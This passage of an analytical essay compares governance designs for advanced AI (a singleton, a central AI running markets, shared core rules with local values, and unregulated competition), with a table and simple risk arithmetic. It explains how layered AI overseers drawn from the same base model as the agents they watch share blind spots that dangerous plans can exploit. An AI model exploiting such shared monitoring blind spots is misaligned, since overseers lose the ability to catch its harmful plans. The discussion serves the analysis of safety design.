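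Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of defence, which they say will be robust if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. If each of four layers independently misses 10% of dangerous plans, one in 10,000 gets past all four. If each layer still misses 10%, but 2% of dangerous plans exploit a blind spot that all four share, about one in 50 gets through, or 200 times as many. Such blind spots are likely if the agents and the AIs that oversee them come from the same base model. The paper treats the possibility that agents are copies of one model as an advantage, since copies are less likely to pursue conflicting aims, but overseers that share that model could be unable to see what is wrong.

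The market would also need an operator, and an operator who can cancel any agent's identity and pause all trading has much of a singleton's power within that market. Tomašev and colleagues list capture of the market's infrastructure among the problems for regulators, along with how to tax agents so that none accumulates too much computing power.

### Four designs

The table compares a singleton with three other arrangements. In the second, a central AI keeps markets as tools but can override them. In the third, communities choose their own aims within rules that apply to everyone.

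| Design | Where facts come from | Who sets the aims | What corrects errors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | Sensors, records, questions and its own trials | Whoever writes its specification | Only the procedures its makers built in | A permanent mistake that covers the whole world |
| Central AI running markets | Prices and bids, plus the AI's own data | The authority that writes its objective, though buyers still rank their own purchases | Shortages and losses for facts, and for aims only people able to overrule the AI | An efficient economy that serves the wrong aims |
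| Shared core rules with local values | Residents, local AIs and prices | Communities, within common limits | Comparison with neighbours, moving away, courts, and amendments to the core | Capture of the core, or a flaw in a base model that everyone uses |
| Unregulated competition | Prices and rivals' results | Owners and paying customers | Bankruptcy and imitation | A race or a weapon that kills everyone, or an economy that no longer needs people |

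Unregulated competition is good at correcting a firm's mistakes about its customers, but it offers no protection against the failures that spread furthest. A central AI that runs markets is safer than a singleton only if somebody outside it can still change its objective. If nobody can, and no other power can challenge it, it is a singleton too, even though it uses prices.

Shared core rules can do better than either extreme if they stop most of the failures that would spread. Suppose 10% of failures among the twenty systems would spread to everyone without them. The chance of ruin is then 9.5%, nearly twice the single ruler's 5%. If the shared rules stop nine in ten of those failures, the chance falls to about 1%. The body that enforces the rules could itself fail ruinously, but the arrangement would still beat the single ruler if that risk were below about 4%.

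A body with a narrow task has a better chance of staying below that figure than a ruler of everything, because it has less to specify. A ban on engineering deadly diseases does not require anyone to decide how to weigh commutes against care visits. But the body enforcing it might need to inspect every laboratory and data centre in the world, and those powers would be useful to anyone who wanted to control much more than laboratories. The Bulletin's proposal is meant to limit this danger by applying strict control only where AI's capabilities are dangerous and leaving the rest to local stewards that users can switch between. If every steward used the same base model, switching would not protect users from a flaw in it.
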